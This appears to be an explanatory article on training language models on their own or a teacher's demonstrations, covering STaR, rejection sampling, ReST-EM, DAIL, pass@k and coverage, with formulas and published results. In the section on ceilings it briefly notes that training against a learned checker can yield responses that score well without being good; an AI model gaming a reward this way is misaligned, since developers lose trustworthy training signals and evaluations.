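# Training language models on demonstrations written by models: self-taught reasoning, expert iteration and distillation

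## Demonstrations written by models instead of people

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous collection of documents, one word at a time. In post-training, developers train it further to answer questions, solve mathematics problems or write working code. One basic tool for post-training is the demonstration, a task paired with a worked response that the model learns to reproduce. People used to write most demonstrations, but models now write a large share of them. For some tasks models have to write them, because no person can do the task well enough to demonstrate it.

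Whether a model trained on model-written demonstrations can surpass the model that wrote them depends partly on which model wrote them and partly on how the demonstrations are selected. Such training looks circular because a model should have little to learn from responses it can already write, and a model that copies a stronger one seems bound to do no better than the model it copies.

### Training on a demonstration

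The standard way to train on demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning. The model reads a task, x, and then goes through the demonstrated response, y, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At every position it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training shifts the model's internal numbers, its parameters θ, so that the token in the demonstration becomes more probable. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, write the quantity to minimise, the loss, as

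L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log pθ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

The term pθ(yₜ | …) is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the demonstration after reading the task and the demonstration's earlier tokens. The sum is over the tokens of the response, and E is the average over all demonstrations. Tokens that the model was unlikely to write add the most to the loss. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one that it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, points out that pretraining uses the same loss. The main change is that developers leave the task's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions.

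The formula for the loss is the same whether or not y is correct, and no matter who wrote it, so training on a confident mistake makes the mistake more probable. Any guarantee that the demonstrations are good has to come from something other than the loss.

### Where human demonstrations run out

One problem with human demonstrations is their cost. Singh and colleagues note that good human data is a bottleneck, especially for complex problem-solving, which takes expert time. More money would not solve the harder problem, which is that people cannot demonstrate or judge some tasks. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can show the right label for an image. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can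 perform them or take in enough of the situation to judge someone else's attempt. Their examples are making economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier and managing the security of a large computer network.

Much of the training on model-written demonstrations uses tasks for which people cannot write a good response but a person or program can still check one. For example, a problem-setter may know that the answer to a competition problem is 77 without having a clear written solution, and a proof-checking program can verify a proof that nobody at the laboratory could have found.

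Some researchers also argue that human demonstrations hold a model back even where experts can supply them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's paper on its reasoning model, says that a model trained to replicate human reasoning has its performance "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars" and never gets to explore better routes that no human would take. The paper offers this hypothesis as a motive for its design, and experiments can test it. In an essay that Crouse (2025) reported in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton made the broader claim that, in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge models can extract from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit".

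Lambert writes that model-written data has "largely won" for supervised fine-tuning, because strong models now produce better responses than most human writers can at scale. He makes an exception for some of the hardest reasoning problems and adds that people are still essential for establishing which answers are true.

### The parts of the loop

In a small example from Lambert, the problem is to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A developer asks a model for sixteen responses, each with written working (a reasoning trace) and a final number in a marked box. A short program extracts the number and checks whether it is 77, the correct answer. The developer discards the responses that fail, does the same for thousands of other problems, and fine-tunes the model on the remaining responses. The new model can then generate responses for another round.

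Every method in this family has a set of problems, a supplier of responses, a checker and a training step, and may repeat the process. The supplier may be the model itself, as in this example of rejection sampling. It may be the model combined with a search through many possible continuations, which is called expert iteration when the process repeats. It may be the model given the correct answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it, a technique called rationalisation that the 2022 method STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) introduced. Or it may be a stronger model, the teacher, whose responses are used to train a student, which is called distillation.

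Methods also differ in how they check responses. An answer key, a set of unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one) and a proof checker all return pass or fail. A second model can instead give each response a graded score, and the developer then has to decide how to select the best responses. Keeping the top response to each problem ensures that every problem is in the training set. Keeping the highest-scoring responses overall can leave some problems out. In Lambert's worked example with five problems, the five highest-scoring responses include two to one problem and none to another.

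Repeating the process matters because a better model may solve problems that the previous one failed every time, and those solutions are then added to the next training set. Developers differ on which model each round should start from. Singh and colleagues train the original base model on the newest data in every round, to keep the result from drifting too far toward one kind of task.

People still write most of the problems, or at least the seed examples from which models write more, as well as the answer keys and the tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) released HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. The set was written entirely by hand because solutions to many existing problems were already in the public code on which models train. Models also learn from human work during pretraining.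 *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, lists as a flaw in its own set-up that the pretraining data "implicitly contains supervision from humans".

Christiano and his co-authors proposed a loop in which the human part is different again. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, the person combines the answers, and the model trains on the combined result. There is no external checker at all. Whatever makes an answer good is implicit in how the person splits and combines. (In their experiments a hand-coded algorithm stood in for the person, on toy problems such as finding the distance between two points in a network.)

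### Four ceilings

Discussions of these methods often center on a "ceiling", the best performance a method can reach however long it runs. People use the word for four different limits without distinguishing them, but a method can raise one and leave the others unchanged.

The limit that *DeepSeek-R1* refers to is the demonstrators' skill. If a model faithfully copies responses written by people, its target is what those people can do.

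Training a model on its own filtered responses involves no human demonstrators, but the filter can keep only what the model writes. If every response to a problem is wrong, the checker rejects them all and the problem drops out of training. The method is therefore limited by the base model's coverage, which is how much probability the model gives to correct responses before training starts.

In distillation, the teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never have written. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, and it still has no solution to copy when the teacher cannot solve a problem, so training is now limited by the teacher's skill instead of the student's coverage.

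Some tasks have no checker. For tasks that superhuman models can solve but people cannot evaluate, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* says "we will not have access to ground truth labels". Checkers can also be wrong. An answer key, for example, accepts a trace that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. When the checker is a learned model, training can also produce responses that score well without being good, which is why *DeepSeek-R1* relies on fixed rules and test cases for its reasoning tasks.

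These errors do the most damage on the hardest problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct response and 1% of the incorrect ones. If the model is right 2% of the time, about 33% of the surviving demonstrations are wrong. If it is right 0.1% of the time, about 91% are wrong. Drawing more samples improves coverage but doesn't change these proportions.

### Measuring coverage with pass@k

To find out what lies within a model's reach, researchers let it try repeatedly. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Drawing exactly k responses per problem gives a noisy figure, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues draw a larger number n (they used 200), count the correct ones, c, and compute for each problem

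pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k responses out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful contains no success. With ten responses, two of them correct, and k = 3, there are 120 possible handfuls, of which 56 are all wrong, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

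A simpler method is to take the observed success rate, here 20%, and compute 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, which gives 49%. This estimator is biased and comes out too low on average, while the formula with combinations is correct on average. The bias arises because the observed rate varies by chance from batch to batch and the curve flattens as the rate rises, so a rate that is too low reduces the result more than a rate that is too high by the same amount increases it.

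If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If training raises the chance per attempt to 80%, pass@1 rises fortyfold, but pass@100 rises only from 87% to nearly 100%, because someone with a hundred attempts and a way to recognise the right answer could usually solve the problem before training. The two figures can also move in opposite directions. If a second problem also starts at 2% and training lowers it to zero, average pass@1 over the two problems rises from 2% to 40%, while average pass@100 falls from 87% to 50%.

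Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use "coverage" to mean the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves. They find that higher coverage directly improves performance in coding and formal proof, where a program can identify a correct answer. Without such a check, a correct response may go unrecognised among ninety-nine wrong ones.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges two weaknesses of pass@k as a test of what a model can do. In mathematics, a model with enough tries may reach the right number through bad reasoning, so someone has to read the traces. And with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, so "solvable" always means solvable within some number of attempts.

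A theoretical definition builds the budget in. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare the model, π̂, with a reference source of responses, π, and define

Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Cov_N is the share of the reference's responses that the model is at least N times less likely to produce than the reference is, so lower is better. If the reference gives some proof a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it 0.0001, the ratio is 1,000. The proof therefore counts as missing for a budget of 100 attempts and as covered for a budget of 10,000. The paper proves that when someone draws about N responses and keeps the best, the shortfall against the reference is of the same order as Cov_N. It also stresses that good coverage is unlikely unless the pretraining data already covers the task reasonably well.

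### Learning from failures as well

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is closely related to these loops. The model writes several responses to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less so. The updated model then writes the next batch. *Tulu 3* (2024), which Lambert co-wrote, introduced the name and describes the method as a simplified form of earlier techniques for bootstrapping a model's reasoning.

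Training on kept demonstrations differs from RLVR in two ways. It discards failed responses, while RLVR trains the model to make them less likely. It also collects a whole dataset from one frozen version of the model before training starts, while RLVR keeps sampling from the latest version. Both methods need some successful responses. RLVR also needs some failures because it learns from the contrast between responses to the same problem. As Lambert explains, it gets no signal from problems the model always or never solves. Many developers therefore restrict training to problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

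Researchers have paired different sources of demonstrations with different ways of checking them, and nine cases cover most of the range. In one, on-policy distillation, the student model writes the text and the teacher model only scores it.

| Case | Who supplies the demonstrations | What checks them |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | The model itself, with the answer in view after a failure | An answer key |
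| Rejection sampling on Meta's LLaMA and Google's PaLM 2 | The model itself, with many responses per problem | Answer keys and unit tests |
| Self-training without an answer key | The model itself | The model's own majority vote or judgement |
| RLVR | The latest version of the model, sampled afresh | A program that matches answers or runs tests |
| Expert iteration in board games and formal proof | The model together with a search procedure | The rules of the game, or a proof checker |
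| Chess models trained on game records | The players in the records | Nothing; the model copies the moves as played |
| Small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | A stronger teacher | Answer checks and filters on the teacher's responses |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probability for each token |
| Demonstrations of good conduct | A model that follows written principles | Usually a model that applies the same principles |

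## STaR: a model trained on its own explanations

By 2022 researchers knew that language models answer many questions better if they write out their reasoning first. Training a model to do this took thousands of hand-written explanations. Putting a few explanations in the prompt required far less writing, but it usually gave lower accuracy than fine-tuning on answers alone. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from datasets with many questions and answers but no explanations, and had the model write the explanations itself.

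### The algorithm

The method needs a pretrained model M, a set of problems with known answers, and a prompt containing about ten worked examples. In one of these examples, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The explanation reasons that the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout, and it picks "grocery cart" from five options. Each round then has five steps:

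1. The current model reads the worked examples and one problem, then writes an explanation and an answer. It always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so each problem gets one attempt.
2. A program compares the answer with the answer key and keeps the explanation if they match.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the program marks the correct answer in the prompt and asks for an explanation again. This is rationalisation. The program keeps the new explanation if it ends in the correct answer.
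4. The program deletes the mark, so the saved demonstration looks as if the model had found the answer unaided.
5. The developers fine-tune the original model M on everything they kept. The resulting model writes the explanations for the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. Each one restarts from M to avoid overfitting, so progress carries over only through the explanations.

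Without steps 3 and 4, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems.

### The filter as a reward

Zelikman and his co-authors show that their filter approximates a standard reinforcement learning method, the policy gradient. Suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Its expected total reward over the dataset is

J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ]

where ŷᵢ is the model's answer to problem i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. To raise J, a developer needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, which gives

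∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(r̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ) ]

where xᵢ is the problem and r̂ᵢ is the explanation. The last factor, ∇ log p, is the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning moves the model to make a text more probable. The reward multiplies it by 1 for a correct answer and by 0 for an incorrect one, which amounts to fine-tuning on the correct responses and discarding the rest. STaR departs from the exact formula by decoding greedily instead of sampling and by taking many training steps on the same batch.

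Rationalised explanations fit the formula less well, because the formula averages over explanations the model writes without help, while rationalised ones come from a model that can see the answer. An exact correction would weight each rationalised explanation by the probability that the model writes it without the hint, divided by the probability that it writes it with the hint. For a hard problem, that weight could be close to zero. STaR gives them all full weight, so it can push the model toward explanations, good or bad, that it would almost never have written without the hint.

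### Results on GPT-J

The experiments used GPT-J, a publicly available model with 6 billion parameters that is very weak by current standards. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without rationalisation and 72.5% with it. A version of GPT-3 about thirty times larger than GPT-J scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone.

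Rationalisation contributed less to that gain when the worked examples were kept in the prompt during fine-tuning. It raised the score from 68.8% to 72.5% in those runs, and from 60.9% to 69.9% in runs without the examples.

In the addition task, the model wrote out each column of a sum with its carry. GPT-J began with less than 1% of two-digit sums correct, and one round with rationalisation raised this to 32%. Without rationalisation, the model generally did badly on sums of a given length until it could handle sums one digit shorter. After 16 rounds of STaR, overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums that showed no working. Once its training set was expanded to include longer sums, the model also solved many sums of nine and ten digits, which it had never trained on.

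People had supplied the column procedure in the worked examples, and GPT-J learned to carry it out reliably, so the model may not have passed its starting limit, even though it appears to have. The STaR paper tested the untrained model without drawing many samples per sum, so its figures do not show whether correct sums were outside the model's coverage or just rare.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a model fine-tuned on answers alone solved 5.8% of the test problems, compared with 10.1% for STaR without rationalisation and 10.7% for STaR with it. Rationalisation supplied explanations for only 0.5% of the training problems, or about 37 of 7,473. The two versions of STaR differed by about eight test problems, and the one with rationalisation had ten more rounds of training, so there is little sign that rationalisation helped.

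### Right answers from bad reasoning

The loop cannot start unless the model already does better than chance. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition.

STaR also works badly where wrong reasoning often leads to the right answer. In arithmetic, a mistake in the working almost always spoils the result, so checking the answer also checks the reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, however, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and simple word association gets about 30%. The STaR paper lists some bad explanations that passed the filter. One question asks what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel runs to its home, and the model explains that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer is a tree. Even more bad explanations would pass on yes-or-no questions, and the paper describes filtering them out as an open problem.

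Rationalisation caused a version of the same fault. In some runs the authors kept examples with hints in the training data so that the model would still be able to use hints. The model then learned that the option marked by the hint was always correct. When asked where Billy might have been waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it argued for the airport and then answered "train station", the marked option.

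An alternative to rationalisation is to generate more varied attempts by raising the sampling temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely. STaR reports that temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 consistently led to worse models than greedy decoding without rationalisation. At the higher temperatures, the model more often reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and its written working became nonsensical.

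Singh and colleagues instead sampled many responses at a higher temperature and dropped rationalisation, also to avoid correct answers with incorrect reasoning. In preliminary experiments, rationalisation had caused a "substantial increase in false positive solutions" of this kind, though they give no figures. The two findings are compatible, since they used Google's much stronger PaLM 2 models, which probably wrote sound solutions often enough for sampling to find them. Most later work seems to have followed their choice. *AdaSTaR* (2025) reviews methods descended from STaR and cites five that draw several samples per problem without rationalisation.

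More recent evidence shows that checking only the final answer can lead a model to memorise false statements from its own reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on factual questions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. They collected false statements from reasoning that had ended in a correct answer, then tested whether the models picked those statements in multiple-choice questions. Recall of the false statements rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. It rose almost as much when the model had retracted the statement later in the same reasoning. The effect was generally strongest on the hardest questions, which are also the ones for which STaR uses rationalisation.

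### V-STaR and Quiet-STaR

Two follow-ups changed how STaR checks solutions. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) kept the incorrect solutions that STaR discards and trained a second model, a verifier, on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. At test time the verifier picks the best of 64 candidate solutions. With Meta's LLaMA 2 models, this raised accuracy in mathematics and coding by 4 to 17 points over earlier self-improvement and verification methods. Part of the margin over STaR comes from the 64 attempts, since the STaR-style model had only one. Using the verifier during training to choose among correct solutions gave no substantial gain on coding problems.

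*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) replaces the answer key with ordinary web text. The model writes a short explanation after every token, and training reinforces the explanations that make the following text easier to predict. Without any training on the test tasks, Mistral 7B improved from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA.

### What the answer key adds

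Rationalisation adds information from outside the model, namely the correct answer, and so it might get past the base model's limit. Bayes' rule shows what an answer alone could contribute. If the model took perfect account of the answer y to a problem x, it would write an explanation r with probability

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

An explanation that the model would never write without a hint has p(r | x) = 0, and its probability is still zero when the answer is given. The formula gives the same mixture of explanations as sampling without hints and keeping every correct response. Perfect rationalisation could therefore save thousands of failed attempts, but it would find only explanations already within the base model's coverage.

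It would also bring in the same proportion of bad reasoning. Suppose a model finds a sound argument once in a thousand attempts and otherwise guesses. On a five-option question, only about 0.5% of the explanations that reach the correct answer are sound. If the answer is a three-digit number, so that a guess has about a one in a thousand chance of being right, about half are sound.

A real model does not follow Bayes' rule exactly. It continues a prompt that contains the answer, and it may write steps that it would never have written without the answer. Those steps could supply the missing idea, or they could be faulty reasoning that ends at the given answer.

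Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, argue for the first possibility. They calculate that training on a correct response helps more when the model already gives that response a reasonable probability. An expert's solution may be so unlike the model's own writing that it teaches little, while an explanation the model wrote with the answer in view is closer to its usual style. In their experiments on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, reinforcement learning with such explanations beat methods that used expert solutions. The calculation assumes that training on one text has little effect on the probability of others. They also judge an explanation by whether it makes the correct answer more probable, but one that simply states the answer would easily pass that test.

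Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found evidence that a model shown the answer can write an explanation that merely rationalizes it. They measured how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token of its explanation. Telling the model to hide the answer made this dependence stronger. They argue that a model trained on such explanations picks up a confident, linear style that fails when it has to search for an answer.

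They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, on explanations that a larger model had written with the answers in view. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a hard school mathematics competition, fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. Rationalisation was probably not the only cause, because the training questions came from a chat service and contained little mathematics. When the model was instead fine-tuned on explanations built around an abstract outline of the reasoning, for questions from the same source, it scored 44.2%. The difference of about 11 points is a rough estimate of how much the answer-led style lowered the score.

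### DAIL: showing the model a whole solution

Unlike an answer key, an expert's solution contains the method, which may be what the model lacks. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) introduced Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), a training method built around such solutions. They took past AIME problems and kept the 417 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 32 attempts. For these they had solutions written by members of an online mathematics community.

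Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions made the model worse. People write for readers who can fill in gaps, so they leave out steps the model needs. DAIL therefore has a frozen copy of the same model, called the teacher, rewrite each solution in its own style with every step included. The rewritten solutions are about four times as long as the originals.

For models that already reason at length, a teacher that can see the solution tends to refer to it openly. In that case, DAIL can have the student, which sees only the problem, propose each token. The program accepts the token if the teacher gives it a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise takes a token from the teacher.

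The rewritten solutions can still contain false bridges, so DAIL also changes the training loss. It adds a third copy of the model, the negative reference, which sees only the final answer and a list of numbers from the solution. With so little to go on, this copy tends to jump from one result to the next without justification. The loss is

L = E[ Σₜ ( KL(student ‖ teacher) − γ · KL(student ‖ negative reference) ) ]

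KL measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are, and γ is 0.1 in DAIL. Lowering the loss pulls the student toward the teacher and pushes it slightly away from the negative reference. The negative reference closely resembles the STaR model when it is given a hint, so DAIL trains its student away from the kind of writing that rationalisation adds to STaR's training set.

The authors tested the trained model on AIME 2024 and 2025 and on two harder sets, BeyondAIME and IMO-AnswerBench:

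| Test | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@128 before | pass@128 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |

The model could solve more problems within 128 attempts but was no more likely to solve one on the first attempt. The AIME gain was seven problems out of 60. Luck could explain part of it, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 128 different guesses would cover about an eighth of them. But pass@128 also rose on BeyondAIME, where answers have no such bound. Reinforcement learning on the same 417 problems left pass@128 roughly unchanged on all three tests.

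Mendes and his co-authors also tried STaR's rationalisation on these problems, and the resulting model did worse than the untrained one. They conclude that on problems this hard, the model cannot write valid reasoning even when given the answer. Most of DAIL's benefit seems to come from the rewritten solutions. On BeyondAIME, training toward the teacher alone gave a pass@128 of 44.0%, and adding the negative reference raised it to 46.0%.

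DAIL can therefore raise the base model's limit, at least when measured over many attempts, but it relies on knowledge from human experts and on a student model that can follow them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, had a pass@128 of 24.0% on BeyondAIME both before and after training.

Results from a related approach are less encouraging. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes its own attempt, and a copy of the model that can see a solution scores each token. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested such copies on problems that the model had failed to solve in 12 attempts. The copies solved 41% to 64% of these problems when they could see the solution and at most 3% when they could not, but fewer than half of the confirmed improvements were self-contained derivations. Training made successes already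 within the student's reach more frequent "rather than unlocking new ones".

In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method that showed the teacher a successful attempt and error messages. It did not improve coding on new problems. Accuracy fell by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points across three models, while reinforcement learning raised it by 2.6 to 4.9 points.

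These methods train on the student's own attempts, whereas DAIL trains on complete rewritten solutions, which may explain some of the disagreement. When Mendes and colleagues tried a version of DAIL that used the student's attempts, it learned extremely slowly, and they suspect this was because the problems were so hard.

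## Rejection sampling on LLaMA and PaLM 2

STaR gives the model one attempt at each problem and a hint if it fails. Two studies from 2023 dropped the hint and gave the model many more attempts at each problem. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used a single round on GSM8K with Meta's LLaMA models and called the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues ran several rounds on harder mathematics and on coding with Google's PaLM 2 models and called their version ReST-EM.

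The name ReST comes from *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, 2023), which introduced the method and tested it on machine translation. A translation gets a graded score, so ReST trains on the same samples several times and raises the passing score each time. ReST-EM needs to train on each set of samples only once because its checker returns pass or fail. It also leaves out the human-written responses that ReST adds to the training set. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data, here the worked solution, is hidden.

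### Filtering as expectation-maximisation

Let r(x, y) be 1 if the checker accepts response y to problem x, and 0 if it rejects it. The model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt is

P(x) = Σ_y r(x, y) · p(y | x)

where the sum runs over every possible response. The aim is to raise log P(x), but nobody can list every possible response. Expectation-maximisation gets around this with a second distribution, q, which gives probability only to accepted responses. For any such q,

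log P(x) ≥ −KL(q ‖ p)

where KL is the same measure of distance as in DAIL's loss. Each round has two steps:

1. In the expectation step, the model stays fixed and q changes until the two sides are equal. This happens when q(y | x) = r(x, y) · p(y | x) / P(x), which is the distribution a developer gets by sampling from the model and discarding the rejected responses.
2. In the maximisation step, q stays fixed and the model's parameters change to bring p closer to q. This means raising the average of log p(y | x) over samples from q, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the accepted responses.

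The two sides are equal after the first step, and the second step never lowers the right-hand side, so the chance of success cannot fall. This guarantee covers only the average over the training problems, and it assumes unlimited samples and a training step that never fits q worse than the current model does.

The formula for q multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, 1/P(x). If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, each correct solution becomes 20 times as likely. A correct solution that was three times as common as another remains so, and one that the model would never write still has a probability of zero. If training could match q perfectly, a second round would change nothing, because the checker would have nothing left to reject. Any gain from further rounds has to come from effects this calculation leaves out. A limited number of samples misses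 rare solutions, and training on one problem can help the model with another.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reach a similar result with a shorter derivation. The gradient of log P(x) equals the average of ∇ log p(y | x) over correct responses, so training on the correct responses to each problem, averaged within the problem, is gradient ascent on log P(x). The simplest policy gradient method does gradient ascent on P(x) itself. Under the logarithm, raising P(x) from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%, which gives hard problems more weight. Davis and Recht see no strong reason to prefer either objective, since a flexible enough model would have the same optimum under both.

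### From 32 attempts to a training set

Singh and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each problem in MATH and 64 to each problem in APPS, a set of programming tasks with unit tests. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time, another 5% of the time and a third never, 32 attempts at each will produce, on average, about 29 correct solutions to the first, 1.6 to the second and none to the third.

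Training on all of these would give the easy problem 18 times as many demonstrations as the hard one. The formula instead gives every solvable problem the same total weight, because the probabilities in q add up to 1. Singh and colleagues therefore kept at most ten solutions per problem, which reduces the ratio to about six. There is still a 19% chance that all 32 attempts at the hard problem fail, in which case it is left out of the training set until the next round. For the problem that the model never solves, P(x) is zero and q is undefined, so the model learns nothing from it.

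The PaLM 2 results are consistent with this. Singh and colleagues sorted the MATH problems by how often the base model solved them, and the largest gains were on problems it already solved 25% to 75% of the time. More recent work shows that finding solutions to more of the hard problems helps. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) took 32,737 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had solved at most once in four attempts. Injecting random embeddings (vectors like those that represent tokens inside the model) made the model's attempts more varied and produced correct solutions to more of the problems. Fine-tuning on those solutions gave a score 1.66 points higher than fine-tuning on solutions from ordinary sampling.

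### Correct solutions and distinct solutions

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned each LLaMA model on the human-written solutions in GSM8K's training set. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 solutions to each training question. A program removed those with a wrong final answer or an arithmetic mistake, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Yuan and colleagues then trained the original pretrained model on both the remaining solutions and the human-written ones.

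| Model | Accuracy with human solutions only | Accuracy with its own solutions added | Correct solutions per question | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2-7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model wrote the most correct solutions, but training on them did not improve it. Its 88.7 correct solutions per question contained fewer than three different calculations. It was right about 89% of the time on the training questions but only 54.6% on the test, so it had probably memorised much of the human working and was repeating it. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 gave 4.77 distinct solutions per question, but Yuan and colleagues do not report a model trained on those.

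Repeated solutions add very little. Keeping the duplicates left accuracy about the same, and slightly lower for three of the four models in that test. More sampling also has diminishing returns. For LLaMA-7B, going from 50 to 100 attempts raised the number of distinct solutions per question only from 3.94 to 5.25, and none of the extra solutions were to new questions.

Pooling solutions from several models worked better. The four 7B and 13B models together generated 12.84 distinct solutions per question, and training on these raised LLaMA-7B to 49.3%. This is partly distillation, since three of the four models were stronger than LLaMA-7B, and the result is still just below the 50.0% that the strongest, LLaMA 2-13B, scored before this training. Training on the pooled solutions raised LLaMA 2-13B to 55.4%, only 0.6 points more than training on its own solutions did.

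LLaMA-33B learned from weaker models. Its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 57.9% when it was trained on solutions from all five models, and including its own solutions made almost no difference. Checking solutions against the answer key had removed most of the weaker models' mistakes and left correct methods that the 33B model rarely wrote itself. However, a 65B model did not improve when trained on the smaller models' pooled solutions.

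These gains are also modest compared with what the models could already do with more attempts. Before any training on model-written solutions, LLaMA-7B scored 48.7% when it answered each question 100 times and a program took the most common answer. After training on the pooled solutions, it scored about the same with a single attempt. Sampling from the four models took roughly 200 hours of processor time and fine-tuning LLaMA-7B took less than ten, while pretraining it took 82,000 hours.

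### Repeating the process on PaLM 2

In the PaLM 2 experiments, test accuracy on MATH rose slightly more for the larger model, PaLM 2-L (6.34 points), than for the smaller PaLM 2-S (5.94 points). One likely reason for the difference from LLaMA-33B is that Singh and colleagues never fine-tuned their models on human solutions to the training problems. They drew the first round's samples from the pretrained model, with a few worked examples in its prompt, so it had fewer worked solutions to memorise. MATH is also much harder than GSM8K, which left more room for improvement.

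Most of the gain on MATH came in the first round. PaLM 2-L reached about 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. To test whether the repetition helped or only the extra data did, the researchers also ran a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, which reached 40.3%. The comparison favours repetition, but only by 1.6 points, and they lacked the resources to repeat the runs. In another experiment, accuracy fell slightly when they increased the number of training questions from 2,000 to 4,000. They attributed this to random variation between runs.

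On coding, the second round made the model worse on both APPS and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising with every round, so the model was probably overfitting to them. The APPS training set has only 2,342 problems, about a third as many as MATH.

Training also raised PaLM 2-L's pass@K at every K tested, usually most at K = 1. The model therefore became more reliable without losing the ability to solve problems that had taken it many attempts, a loss that can occur under RLVR. With a majority vote over 64 attempts per problem, accuracy on MATH rose from 44.0% to 48.8%.

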